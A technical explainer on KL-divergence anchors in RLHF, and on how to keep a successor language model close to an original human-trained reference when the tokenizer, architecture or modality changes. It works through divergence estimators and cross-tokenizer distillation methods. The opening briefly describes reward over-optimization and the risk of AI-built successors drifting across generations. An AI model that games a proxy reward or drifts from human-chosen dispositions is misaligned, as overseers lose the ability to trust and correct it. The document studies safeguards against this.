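# Keeping a new language model close to its original when the tokenizer, architecture or modality changes

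## What a KL anchor is and what a redesign breaks

A KL anchor is a term in a language model's training objective that penalizes the model for departing from a second, frozen model, called the reference model. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers use KL anchors mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model writes responses, a scoring model built from human preferences grades them, and the training algorithm makes the well-graded responses more likely. The grades are only a proxy for what people want. Training that optimizes too strongly for them can produce a model that repeats itself, switches languages or writes readable mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers, and the penalty limits this optimization. According to Lambert (2026), in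 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations include such a penalty as of 2026.

The reference is ordinarily an earlier version of the model being trained, usually the one that has just been trained to follow instructions. The two differ only in the values of their weights, so they can be compared directly. The comparison becomes difficult when the reference is the original model of a line and the model being trained is a successor, perhaps several generations later, with a new tokenizer, a new architecture or new kinds of input.

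The argument for using so distant a reference is that AI systems may come to do much of the work of building their successors. If each generation is kept close only to the one before it, small departures can add up to a result that no person chose. Using the original human-trained model as the reference gives every generation the same fixed standard. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it reported that users hand the model coding work that used to need close supervision, though a vendor's account of its customers is weak evidence about who will build the next model.

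### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model handles text in units called tokens rather than letter by letter. A tokenizer, a fixed procedure that comes with the model, cuts the text into these tokens, each of which has a number in a finite vocabulary. At every position, the model uses the tokens so far to give each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end.

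Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The builder starts with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, as the first tokens. The builder then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large text sample, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens and rare words as several. The finished tokenizer applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has a tokenizer of this kind, and *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that its tokens average 4.35 bytes in English and 3.84 in Chinese.

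Write x for a prompt, y for a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and π for the model. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after everything that precedes it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

### The divergence and the objective

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken over outcomes drawn from P:

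KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, yes and no. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the model in training gives yes 0.9 and no 0.1. The divergence from the model in training to the reference is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. In the other direction it is about 0.51 nats. Because the two directions can give different values, KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one.

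RLHF normally uses the reverse KL, which averages over responses from the model being trained. It is large when that model puts substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model. The forward KL averages over the reference's responses and is large when the model being trained gives very low probability to text that the reference would often produce.

With π₀ for the reference and r(x, y) for the reward, the standard objective is to maximize, averaged over prompts,

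E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))

where the expectation E runs over responses that π writes and the number β sets the price of departure. The best possible π has a closed form, which Lambert derives:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities total one. Substituting the logarithm of π⋆ into KL(π ‖ π⋆) gives KL(π ‖ π₀) minus the expected reward divided by β, plus log Z(x). The objective therefore equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the optimum.

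So the optimum is the reference distribution, reweighted according to reward. If yes has a reward of 1 and no has a reward of 0 in the example above, β = 1 raises the probability of yes from 50 percent to 73 percent, and β = 0.1 raises it to 99.995 percent. Two responses with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward. How much protection this gives in practice depends on what a limit on average divergence can rule out.

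### From whole responses to single tokens

Nobody can sum over all possible responses. The chain rule for KL divergence makes the calculation manageable. Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the log-ratio of two models splits into one log-ratio per token:

log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] = Σₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Now average over responses that π writes. Hold the tokens before position t fixed, and the average of the t-th term over the next token is by definition the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position. The sequence-level KL is thus the sum of the token-level divergences, each averaged over the beginnings that π itself produces:

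KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x)) = E Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

This equation is exact. Suppose the yes-or-no example continues for one more token, and the two models agree completely after "yes" but diverge by 0.5 nats after "no". The total is 0.37 + 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 0.5, or 0.42 nats. The disagreement after "no" adds little because the model in training gives "no" a probability of only 0.1.

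In Lambert's example code, the model in training writes a response, and the program passes the same token IDs through both that model and the original. It then adds up the log-probabilities each model gives those tokens and subtracts one total from the other. The result for a single response can be negative, but the average over many responses converges on the true KL divergence.

### What the calculation takes for granted

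Most of the assumptions behind a KL anchor are implicit in the step that passes the same token IDs through both models. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) state two of them in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*. Both distributions must cover the same vocabulary, and the text preceding a given position must be the same in both models.

A new tokenizer breaks the KL anchor in two ways. A token in the new vocabulary may have no entry in the old one, so the log-ratio has no denominator. The same position in the two token sequences may also follow different text. Suppose one tokenizer cuts "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful", and another cuts it into "unhelp" and "ful". At the second position, one model has read "un" and the other "unhelp", so they are predicting what follows different text. After the word, positions stay off by one until another difference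 in tokenization cancels the shift. Wang and colleagues found a real mismatch in the marker that closes a model's reasoning before its answer, which one tokenizer held as a single token and the other cut into three.

The failure can also go unnoticed. If the new vocabulary is smaller than the old one, every token ID the program looks up exists in the old model's table, so the code returns a KL value without an error even though it is comparing unrelated pieces of text.

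The models must also meet two further conditions. Both must give a computable probability for the text, and the reference must accept the prompts and be able to produce the kinds of output that the new model handles. A change of architecture often leaves the probabilities computable, because the formula uses only the models' output probabilities, not the layers that produced them. An exception is a successor that drafts a whole passage and revises it over several passes, since it may offer no next-token probabilities to multiply. A new modality (a kind of input or output, such as pictures or sound) can break the second condition. A text-only reference cannot read a prompt that contains a photograph, so π₀(y | x) is undefined for that prompt, though it is still defined for every prompt in plain text. If the new model can produce an output that the reference never can, that output's probability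 under the reference is either undefined or zero, and a zero makes the divergence infinite.

Closeness still makes sense after a change of tokenizer, because each model still defines a distribution over finished texts. One can compare these distributions whatever tokens produced them, though doing so takes extra computation.

### Redesigns that have already happened

The move from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 in February 2026 brought three kinds of change at once. The Qwen3.5-9B model card lists a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, including unused rows that pad the table to a convenient size. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives 151,669 entries for the Qwen3 vocabulary. Alibaba (2026) said that the new series takes text, images and video as input and produces text, and that it covers 201 languages and dialects, up from 119. The wider coverage is a plausible reason for the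 larger vocabulary, which The Decoder reported should speed up processing by 10 to 60 percent for most languages.

The architecture changed too. In three of every four layers, the 9B model replaces ordinary attention, in which the network looks back over all earlier tokens, with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that carries forward a running summary of fixed size. This doesn't cause problems for a KL anchor, since Qwen3.5 still predicts one token after another. The new vocabulary does, even though the two tokenizers cut text in much the same way. Wang and colleagues compared the segmentations of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-2B and found an overlap of 0.92 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number that appear in either set. If both tokenizers produce about as many tokens, roughly 4 percent of the tokens on each side have no exact counterpart. A good translation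 may still be possible with so few mismatches, but a comparison by position number is unreliable because a single mismatch can misalign the tokens after it. Models from other developers overlapped less with Qwen3.5-2B, at 0.87 for GLM-Z1-9B and 0.81 for MiniMax-M2.7.

Anthropic made a similar change in Claude Opus 4.7, which it numbered as a minor update. According to the announcement, the updated tokenizer produces roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6's for the same input, depending on the content. Willison wrote in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that, as far as he could tell, Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change the tokenizer. The release also raised the maximum image size to about 3.75 megapixels, more than three times the earlier limit, so a prompt can include an image too large for the older model even though both models accept images.

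*One Byte, One Token* describes a more radical conversion, which cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384: the 256 bytes, 35 named special symbols and 93 placeholders. Sequences became about four times as long. The conversion script identifies the old entries by name rather than by an offset in their numbering, and any comparison across vocabularies needs similar care.

Many new models keep their predecessor's tokenizer. Anthropic's migration guide says that Claude Fable 5.1 shares its tokenizer with Claude Fable 5. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that vocabulary sizes are nearly constant within a family released together: all Llama 2 models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, have 32,000 entries, and the Qwen2.5 models all have about 152,000. Sizes vary much more over time and across developers, reaching 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss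 models of August 2025. Park and colleagues give a reason to expect further growth. A larger vocabulary encodes text in fewer tokens, and its main drawback, a bigger table of token entries, becomes negligible in models above 100 billion parameters. A developer who wants to keep one reference for many generations should therefore plan for the tokenizer to change at some point, though not at every release.

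### Anchors and teachers

Almost all the methods for comparing models across tokenizers come from distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or probabilities of another, the teacher. The student's loss at each position is a divergence between the teacher's next-token distribution and its own, so the loss is lowest when the two match at every position. An anchored model is trained to increase a reward as well as to stay close to its reference. Its optimum is therefore the reweighted reference π⋆, which differs from the reference wherever the reward distinguishes between responses.

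KL anchoring and distillation are nevertheless mathematically close. If the reward in the anchored objective is set to zero, the objective becomes reverse-KL distillation with the reference model as teacher. The resemblance is strongest in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text the student has just generated, as the frozen reference does for the model in training under a KL penalty. A method that supplies the teacher's probabilities in the student's vocabulary could, in principle, also supply the reference's probabilities for a KL penalty.

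Experimental results from distillation carry over to anchoring less easily than the formulas do. Distillation usually trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, and researchers judge it by the student's scores in mathematics or programming. An anchor ties a successor to an original that is probably weaker, and it succeeds if the successor keeps the original's dispositions, which a benchmark of skills may not measure. Wang and colleagues also leave out a small share of positions where the teacher's probabilities do not translate well. In distillation, this means the student learns slightly less, but under an anchor, the reward can pull the model away from the reference at those positions without a penalty.

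## Divergence between tokens and divergence between texts

The usual KL penalty adds up comparisons between next-token distributions, but people read the finished text. This difference rarely matters when both models share a tokenizer. When their tokenizers differ, a developer has to choose whether to measure divergence over the next token, the whole token sequence or the finished text.

### Three divergences

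A token-level divergence compares two models' next-token distributions at one position. The models must therefore share a vocabulary and have matching token positions, and these conditions no longer hold when the tokenizer changes.

A divergence over token sequences treats each complete list of tokens as one outcome. The usual penalty measures this divergence, which also fails when the new model produces a token that the reference lacks.

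A text-level divergence treats each finished text as one outcome, whatever tokens produced it. Write d(t) for the text that a token sequence t spells. The probability that a model π answers the prompt x with the text s is the sum over all the sequences that spell s:

π_text(s | x) = Σ π(t | x), over every t with d(t) = s

The text-level divergence from π to the reference π₀ is then

KL_text(π ‖ π₀) = Σₛ π_text(s | x) · log [π_text(s | x) / π₀_text(s | x)]

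This formula doesn't depend on a vocabulary, so the two models can have entirely different ones. The reference only has to give a nonzero probability to every text that the new model can generate. A reference whose tokenizer starts from the 256 bytes normally meets this condition, because its tokens can spell any byte string and the model gives every token a probability above zero. Special tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, don't represent ordinary text, so the developer must match them by hand. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that every token-level model has a byte-level equivalent that gives each finished text the same probability, though computing it takes a separate algorithm.

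Measuring in tokens also makes results hard to compare, because different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Byte Language Models* (2026) proves that the total information in a source of texts doesn't depend on the tokenizer if the tokenizer always splits a text the same way and loses nothing. Tokenizing then relabels each text without changing its probability. A divergence per byte is therefore comparable across tokenizers, unlike a divergence per token.

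### A two-letter example

Suppose two models write only two-letter texts made of "a" and "b". Model P has a token for the pair "ab" and writes the other three texts letter by letter. Model Q has tokens only for the single letters.

| Text | P's tokens | Probability under P | Probability under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | a, a | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ab | ab | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| ba | b, a | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| bb | b, b | 0.1 | 0.2 |

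The text-level divergence follows directly from the two columns of probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.105 nats

Computing the divergence letter by letter gives the same total. P begins with "a" 70 percent of the time and Q 60 percent, which contributes 0.022 nats. After an "a", P continues with "b" five times in seven and Q half the time, which gives a divergence of 0.095 nats, weighted by 0.7. After a "b", the divergence is 0.057 nats, weighted by 0.3. The sum is 0.022 + 0.066 + 0.017, or 0.105 nats. The chain rule works here because both models have a distribution over letters, even though P doesn't generate text in letters.

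Comparing first tokens instead can give the wrong divergence. P's first token is "ab" with probability 0.5, "a" with 0.2 and "b" with 0.3. Q has no token "ab", so a simple program might drop it and rescale the other two probabilities to add up to one. P then seems to start with "a" 40 percent of the time, but its text actually starts with "a" 70 percent of the time. The program computes a divergence of 0.081 nats at this position, almost four times the correct value for the first letter.

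The direction of the error is worse than its size. P starts with "a" more often than Q does, but appears to do so less often in the rescaled numbers. A penalty based on them would push P to start with "a" even more often, moving it away from Q when it is supposed to stay close.

### One text, many tokenizations

In the example, each text corresponds to only one sequence of tokens, but real vocabularies allow many. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes a vocabulary that contains a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" can then be split into tokens as cab, c + ab, ca + b or c + a + b. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

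The tokenizer always produces one of these sequences, the canonical tokenization. Training data contains only canonical sequences, but a trained model still gives the others a little probability. The true probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, and computing that sum is called marginalization. Most programs score only the canonical sequence.

The divergence over token sequences can also differ from the text-level divergence when models share a tokenizer, because the same text can be tokenized in more than one way. Suppose P and Q both have the tokens a, b and ab. P produces the text "ab" as one token with probability 0.4 and as two tokens with probability 0.1, while Q does so with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. The text probabilities haven't changed, so the text-level divergence is still 0.105 nats, but the divergence over token sequences is 0.127 nats.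 The additional 0.022 nats come from a difference in how often the models split "ab" into two tokens, which isn't visible in the text.

Decoding tokens into text never increases the KL divergence between two models. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states in its general form. Applying the same operation to the outcomes of two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. By the chain rule, the token-level divergence exceeds the text-level divergence by exactly the average divergence between the two models' choices of tokenization for a given text. An ordinary KL penalty with a shared tokenizer is therefore slightly stricter than necessary, and a limit on it also limits the text-level divergence.

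*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) measures how much probability a program misses when it scores only the canonical tokenization. Cao and Rimell trained an English and a German model on news and sampled 128 tokenizations of each test document. They estimated each document's total probability by importance sampling, which divides the model's probability for each sampled tokenization by the probability of drawing it and averages the results. On English news from the test set, the best estimate reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each word, only from 22.62 to 22.56. The reduction was larger on text unlike the training data, reaching 1.9 percent on scientific abstracts and 0.9 percent on German web pages.

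Chirkova and colleagues extended the measurement to GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, whose tokenizers don't supply probabilities for alternative tokenizations. They went through each text in blocks of about a word, used the language model to score up to 128 tokenizations of each block, and drew one in proportion to its score. They repeated this 30 times per text. Counting the other tokenizations usually lowered the negative log-probability by less than 0.5 percent. For GPT-2, the reduction was 0.45 percent on Wikipedia, 1.6 percent on Twitter posts and 2.0 percent on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM, it ranged from 0.1 percent in French to 1.3 percent in Basque. Long, rare words such as "temnospondyls" accounted for much of the reduction.

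The percentages in the two studies use different scales. Cao and Rimell's 1.9 percent is a change in perplexity, which is only about 0.4 percent of the negative log-probability. Both studies' estimates of the gap are probably also too low, because the logarithm of a noisy average is, on average, below the logarithm of the true value. On the German web pages, the simplest sampling method gave a perplexity of 206.9, worse than the 194.0 from the best single tokenization. The true probability of a text is a sum over all its tokenizations and can't be smaller than any one term, so the sampler had missed most of the probability.

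In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) define the canonicality rate Z as the probability that a complete sequence drawn from a model is canonical. Scoring only canonical sequences gives text probabilities that add up to Z instead of one. Discarding all other sequences and dividing the remaining probabilities by Z lowers the KL divergence from the training data distribution to the model by exactly −log Z.

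For Llama 3.1-8B, they estimated that this correction saves 1.4 bits per text. That implies a canonicality rate of roughly 0.4, so more than half of the complete sequences the model generates would contain a noncanonical piece. This is consistent with the small gaps that Chirkova and colleagues measured, because a single unusual token makes a long sequence noncanonical, even if the canonical tokenization of any given text has nearly all of that text's probability.

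If both models write only canonical sequences, each text has exactly one token sequence per model, so multiplying the token probabilities gives the exact text probability without marginalizing. Rejection sampling enforces this by drawing complete sequences until one is canonical. It preserves the ratios between canonical sequences but takes 1/Z attempts on average, where Z is the probability that a drawn sequence is canonical. Another method needs less computation. At each step, it blocks every next token that would break canonicality and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Vieira and colleagues prove that this stepwise method also brings the model closer to the training distribution, and *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) reaches a similar result. However, the method changes the ratios between texts. That may be harmless if the aim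 is to predict text well, which is how Vieira and colleagues judged it. But if the original model is used as an anchor, the successor stays close to a slightly altered version of it.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Averaging the log-ratios of sampled responses, as the usual penalty does, is called plain Monte Carlo estimation. For the text-level divergence, with M texts drawn from the model in training, it gives:

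estimate = (1/M) · Σ log [π_text(sₘ | x) / π₀_text(sₘ | x)]

The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but an estimate from a small sample can be far off. In the two-letter example, the text "ab" gives a log-ratio of 0.51, "ba" gives 0, "aa" gives −0.41 and "bb" gives −0.69. Three samples in ten are negative. A single sample has a standard deviation of 0.45 nats, more than four times the quantity it estimates. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 1,800 samples.

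Many RLHF libraries use a variant that John Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds a correction to each log-ratio: the reference's probability divided by the new model's probability, minus one. The correction averages to zero and makes every estimate non-negative.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes an alternative called Rao-Blackwellization, after a theorem in statistics. The program still samples a response, but at each position it replaces the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. This removes the part of the noise that comes from drawing one token rather than another. In the two-letter example, with letters as tokens, a sample that starts with "a" gives 0.116 nats and one that starts with "b" gives 0.078. The average is still 0.105, but the standard deviation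 falls from 0.45 to 0.02. No estimate can be negative, because each term is a KL divergence. The method adds little computation, since both models compute their full next-token distributions anyway.

The gains are smaller in real models. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the reference, the version before this training, using 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. With one response per prompt, the plain and Rao-Blackwellized estimators both gave a mean of 6.76, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11, so the plain estimator would need about twice as many samples for the same precision. Schulman's variant was much worse, with a mean of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54, because a few responses were far more likely under the reference than under the trained model.

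Amini and colleagues also tested the Rao-Blackwellized estimator in a KL anchor. They trained 18 models with each of the two estimators, varying the strength of the penalty, and looked for the models that no other model beat on both reward and closeness to the reference. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator produced 76 percent of those models. This is evidence about anchoring rather than distillation, but it comes from a small model and a simple task.

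In these experiments, both models used the same tokenizer. Rao-Blackwellization requires two next-token distributions over the same outcomes, so it doesn't work directly when the tokenizers differ. It works again if the developer first converts both models' predictions to predictions over bytes. The plain estimator works with any pair of tokenizers because it requires only the total probability each model assigns to the finished text, but those totals are hard to obtain.

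### Two errors in opposite directions

The easiest way to estimate the text-level divergence across tokenizers is to sample a response from the successor, record the log-probability of the sampled tokens, decode the response to text, tokenize that text with the old tokenizer and score it with the reference. Each model then scores one tokenization of the text instead of all of them, which biases the estimate in one direction for the successor and in the opposite direction for the reference.

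The sampled tokens are only one way for the successor to write the text, so their probability is at most the probability of the text. This makes the numerator of the log-ratio too small and understates the divergence. On average, the shortfall equals the entropy of the successor's tokenization given the text, that is, how uncertain one would still be about the tokens after reading the text. For the reference, the canonical tokens have at most the reference's full probability for the text. The denominator is then too small, which overstates the divergence. With H for that entropy and c₀(s) for the canonical tokenization's share of the reference's probability for the text s, the estimate averages

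KL_text − H(tokens | text) + E[−log c₀(s)]

The two-letter example shows how large these errors can be when both models can produce "ab" in two ways. The canonical tokenization is the single token "ab".

| How P's probability is scored | How Q's probability is scored | Average estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All tokenizations | All tokenizations | 0.105 |
| Sampled tokens | All tokenizations | −0.145 |
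| All tokenizations | Canonical tokens | 0.308 |
| Sampled tokens | Canonical tokens | 0.058 |

The second row is negative on average, so collecting more samples wouldn't help. The two errors in the last row partly cancel only because of the numbers chosen.

The example exaggerates the problem, since P spells "ab" unusually one time in five. But the small percentages that Chirkova and colleagues found can still matter for a KL penalty, because a KL divergence is often a small difference between two large log-probabilities. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the missed probability amounted to 0.005 bits per character. Over a response of 1,000 characters, that adds up to 5 bits, or about 3.5 nats, which is not negligible compared with a divergence like the one Amini and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough, because Chirkova and colleagues scored text written by people, while an anchor requires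 the reference's probability for text that the successor wrote.

Scoring the successor on the canonical tokens of its own text reduces the understatement, as long as the canonical tokenization is the most likely one. If both models also do poorly on the same rare words, some of the remaining error cancels out. Importance sampling can reduce the errors further, but sampling dozens of tokenizations for each response is better suited to an occasional audit than to a training run.

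Schulman's correction averages zero only if both probabilities refer to the same outcomes. When the program scores the successor by its sampled tokens and the reference by the whole text, the correction counts each text once for every tokenization that the successor could have used. In the example, the correction averages 0.3 instead of zero and turns an estimate of −0.145 into 0.155, which is still wrong but looks plausible because it is positive.

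### Comparing models on a fixed set of texts

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) estimates the KL divergence between two models without sampling from either. It uses 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes, from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Each model scores every passage with its own tokenizer, and the list of log-probabilities is the model's log-likelihood vector. The method subtracts each model's average from its vector, then divides the squared distance between the two vectors by the number of passages. The result is approximately twice the KL divergence between the models.

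This works because, for similar distributions, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the log-ratio. Let r be the log-ratio of P to Q for a text. Because Q's probabilities add up to one, the average of e^(−r) over texts from P is also one. For small r, e^(−r) is close to 1 − r + r²/2, so the average of r, which is the KL divergence, is close to half the average of r². In the two-letter example, half the variance is 0.100 nats, and the true divergence is 0.105. The method then replaces texts from P with the fixed passages, which is reasonable if both models are close to the distribution the passages came from.

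The method takes little compute, because a new model has to score the passages only once before it can be compared with every earlier model. This took about ten minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters. Subtracting the average also removes any error from canonical scoring that is the same for every passage. But the resulting distance is symmetric, so it can't distinguish forward from reverse KL.

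The map covers 1,018 models with many different tokenizers, so its distances are in bits per byte. But the researchers tested the approximation only on models with Llama 2's tokenizer. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the squared distance and the summed token-level divergences had a correlation of 0.89 across passages. Across pairs drawn from 287 models, the correlation was 0.90, but this was with another approximation, because the researchers couldn't compute the true divergence between texts.

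*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) extends the method to responses given a prompt, which is closer to what an anchor compares. The rank correlation between the method's distances and plain Monte Carlo estimates from the models' own responses was 0.94 for eight models and 0.83 for 24. These correlations show that the method puts pairs of models in roughly the right order, but they don't test whether the distances have the right size. They also cover all pairs together, so they don't isolate the effect of a different tokenizer.

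The larger distances may be inaccurate. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) used the original 10,000 passages and found a median of 0.40 bits per byte between a model and its fine-tuned version, 0.95 between models of the same type and 2.2 between models chosen at random across types. The passages contain only about 0.71 bits of information per byte. Taken literally, a divergence of 2.2 would mean that encoding one model's text with another model's probabilities wastes three times that amount. Such models are probably too far apart for the approximation to work, a risk that Oyama and colleagues also point out. Storing a model's weights with 8 bits each produced a median distance of 0.44, slightly more than fine-tuning did, even though only fine-tuning is meant to change what a model does.

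Log-likelihood vectors are therefore more useful to a developer for ranking several candidate successors by their closeness to the original than for setting a numerical limit on divergence. The vectors also depend on the choice of texts, so a successor could appear close to the original even if it responds very differently to a rare kind of request that none of the texts resemble.

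## Matching ranks, shared tokens and spans across two tokenizers

When two models share a tokenizer, we can compare their full next-token distributions at every position. Since 2024, distillation researchers have tried to make this comparison for models with different tokenizers. Their methods sort probabilities, match tokens with the same spelling, convert one vocabulary into the other or compare short stretches of text. All the experiments in this section are distillation experiments, and none trained a model on a separate reward while keeping it close to a reference.

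### One sentence, cut two ways

If the reference's tokenizer cuts numbers into single digits, it splits the sentence "Pay $120 now" into six tokens: "Pay", " $", "1", "2", "0" and " now". If the successor's tokenizer keeps numbers of up to three digits whole, it produces four: "Pay", " $", "120" and " now". *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference between Qwen3, which splits numbers into digits, and Llama 3, which has 1,100 tokens for two- and three-digit numbers.

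Suppose also that the reference follows "Pay $" with one of four amounts and then " now":

| Amount | Reference's tokens | Successor's token | Probability under the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1, 2, 0 | 120 | 0.4 |
| 125 | 1, 2, 5 | 125 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 1, 2 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 5, 0 | 50 | 0.2 |

The reference's first digit is therefore "1" with probability 0.8 and "5" with probability 0.2. After "12", it outputs "0" half the time, and "5" and " now" a quarter of the time each.

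Suppose a faithful successor gives all four amounts the same probabilities as the reference. An altered successor swaps two of those probabilities, giving $120 a probability of 0.2 and $125 a probability of 0.4. The text-level forward KL is zero for the faithful successor and 0.139 nats for the altered one. A good comparison across tokenizers should come close to these values.

Most methods begin by finding the aligned spans, which are stretches of text that start and end at a token boundary in both tokenizers. *CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) finds them with a scan that starts both token sequences at the same character and adds tokens to whichever side ends earlier until both sides end at the same character. "Pay $120 now" has four aligned spans: "Pay", " $", "120" and " now". Three of them contain one token from each tokenizer, while "120" contains three of the reference's tokens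 and one of the successor's.

### Matching by rank

Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), which Boizard and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares models with different vocabularies by ignoring which token each probability belongs to. It sorts each model's next-token probabilities from largest to smallest, pads the shorter list with zeros and adds up the absolute differences at each rank.

After "Pay $", the reference's sorted list is 0.8 and 0.2, and the faithful successor's is 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The distance between them is 0.8, although the two models produce the same texts with the same probabilities. The altered successor has the same sorted list as the faithful one, so its distance is also 0.8. A third successor that produced $50 with probability 0.8 and $120 with probability 0.2 would have a distance of zero.

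In its original form, ULD also pairs positions by number until the shorter sequence ends. It would next compare the reference's prediction after "Pay $1" with the successor's prediction after "Pay $120". Each model puts all its probability on one token, so the distance is zero, even though the reference predicts "2" and the successor predicts " now".

Rank matching preserves only how certain each model is. This can help a student a little, but it can also harm it. In *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud (2026) used ULD to train Qwen2.5-7B-Base on its own responses, with IBM's Granite-4.1-8B as the teacher. The student's average score rose from 24.6 to 33.4 percent in mathematics but fell from 34.5 to 20.9 percent in programming. Rank matching is unsuitable for an anchor because a model that refuses a request 90 percent of the time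 and one that complies 90 percent of the time can have identical sorted probabilities.

### Matching shared tokens

GOLD, which Patiño and colleagues at Hugging Face published in 2025, applies an ordinary KL divergence to tokens spelled the same in both vocabularies and matches the remaining tokens by rank.

This works well for "Pay", " $" and " now", but fails for the amount. Both vocabularies contain the digit "1", so GOLD treats it as shared. After "Pay $", the reference gives "1" a probability of 0.8, while the faithful successor gives it almost none because it writes the whole number as one token. The KL term becomes very large and pushes the successor to write "1" as a separate token. Sreenivas and colleagues show that this also lowers the probabilities of unshared tokens such as "120", since next-token probabilities must add up to one. The rank term also pairs unshared tokens with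 unrelated ones.

Sreenivas and colleagues found a large effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Llama-3.2-1B solved 5.7 percent of them before distillation. After training with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, it solved 14.6 percent with ULD and only 2.6 percent with GOLD. With Phi-4-mini as the teacher, whose tokenizer has the same multi-digit number tokens as Llama's, it solved 16.5 percent with GOLD. The size of the failure depends on the implementation. Yang and colleagues tested GOLD on the same Qwen and Llama models with a different divergence and another way of finding the spans, and the Llama model solved 11.7 percent.

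SimCT, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2026 for on-policy distillation, extends the comparison from shared tokens to short continuations that both tokenizers can express. For example, the successor can write "120" as one token and the reference can write it as three. This recovers the comparison that GOLD loses, but a position with no such continuation still contributes nothing.

### Projecting one vocabulary onto the other

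Another approach converts the successor's probabilities into the reference's vocabulary. X-Token, by Sreenivas and colleagues, does this for a student model and a teacher model, using a table with a row for each student token and a column for each teacher token. If a token is in both vocabularies, its row points only to the matching column. Otherwise, the teacher's tokenizer splits the student's token into pieces, which get weights of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on. X-Token keeps at most four pieces and rescales their weights to add up to one.

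The row for "120" therefore assigns about 90 percent of its probability to "1", 9 percent to "2" and 1 percent to "0". The first piece gets most of the weight because it is the only one that the teacher predicts directly from the same preceding text. The table converts the faithful successor's distribution to 0.722 for "1", 0.184 for "5", 0.072 for "2" and 0.022 for "0". The forward KL from the reference is then 0.099 nats for the faithful successor, when it should be zero, and 0.097 nats for the altered one. The projection makes the altered successor look slightly closer to the reference than the faithful one because "120" and "125" both project mainly onto "1".

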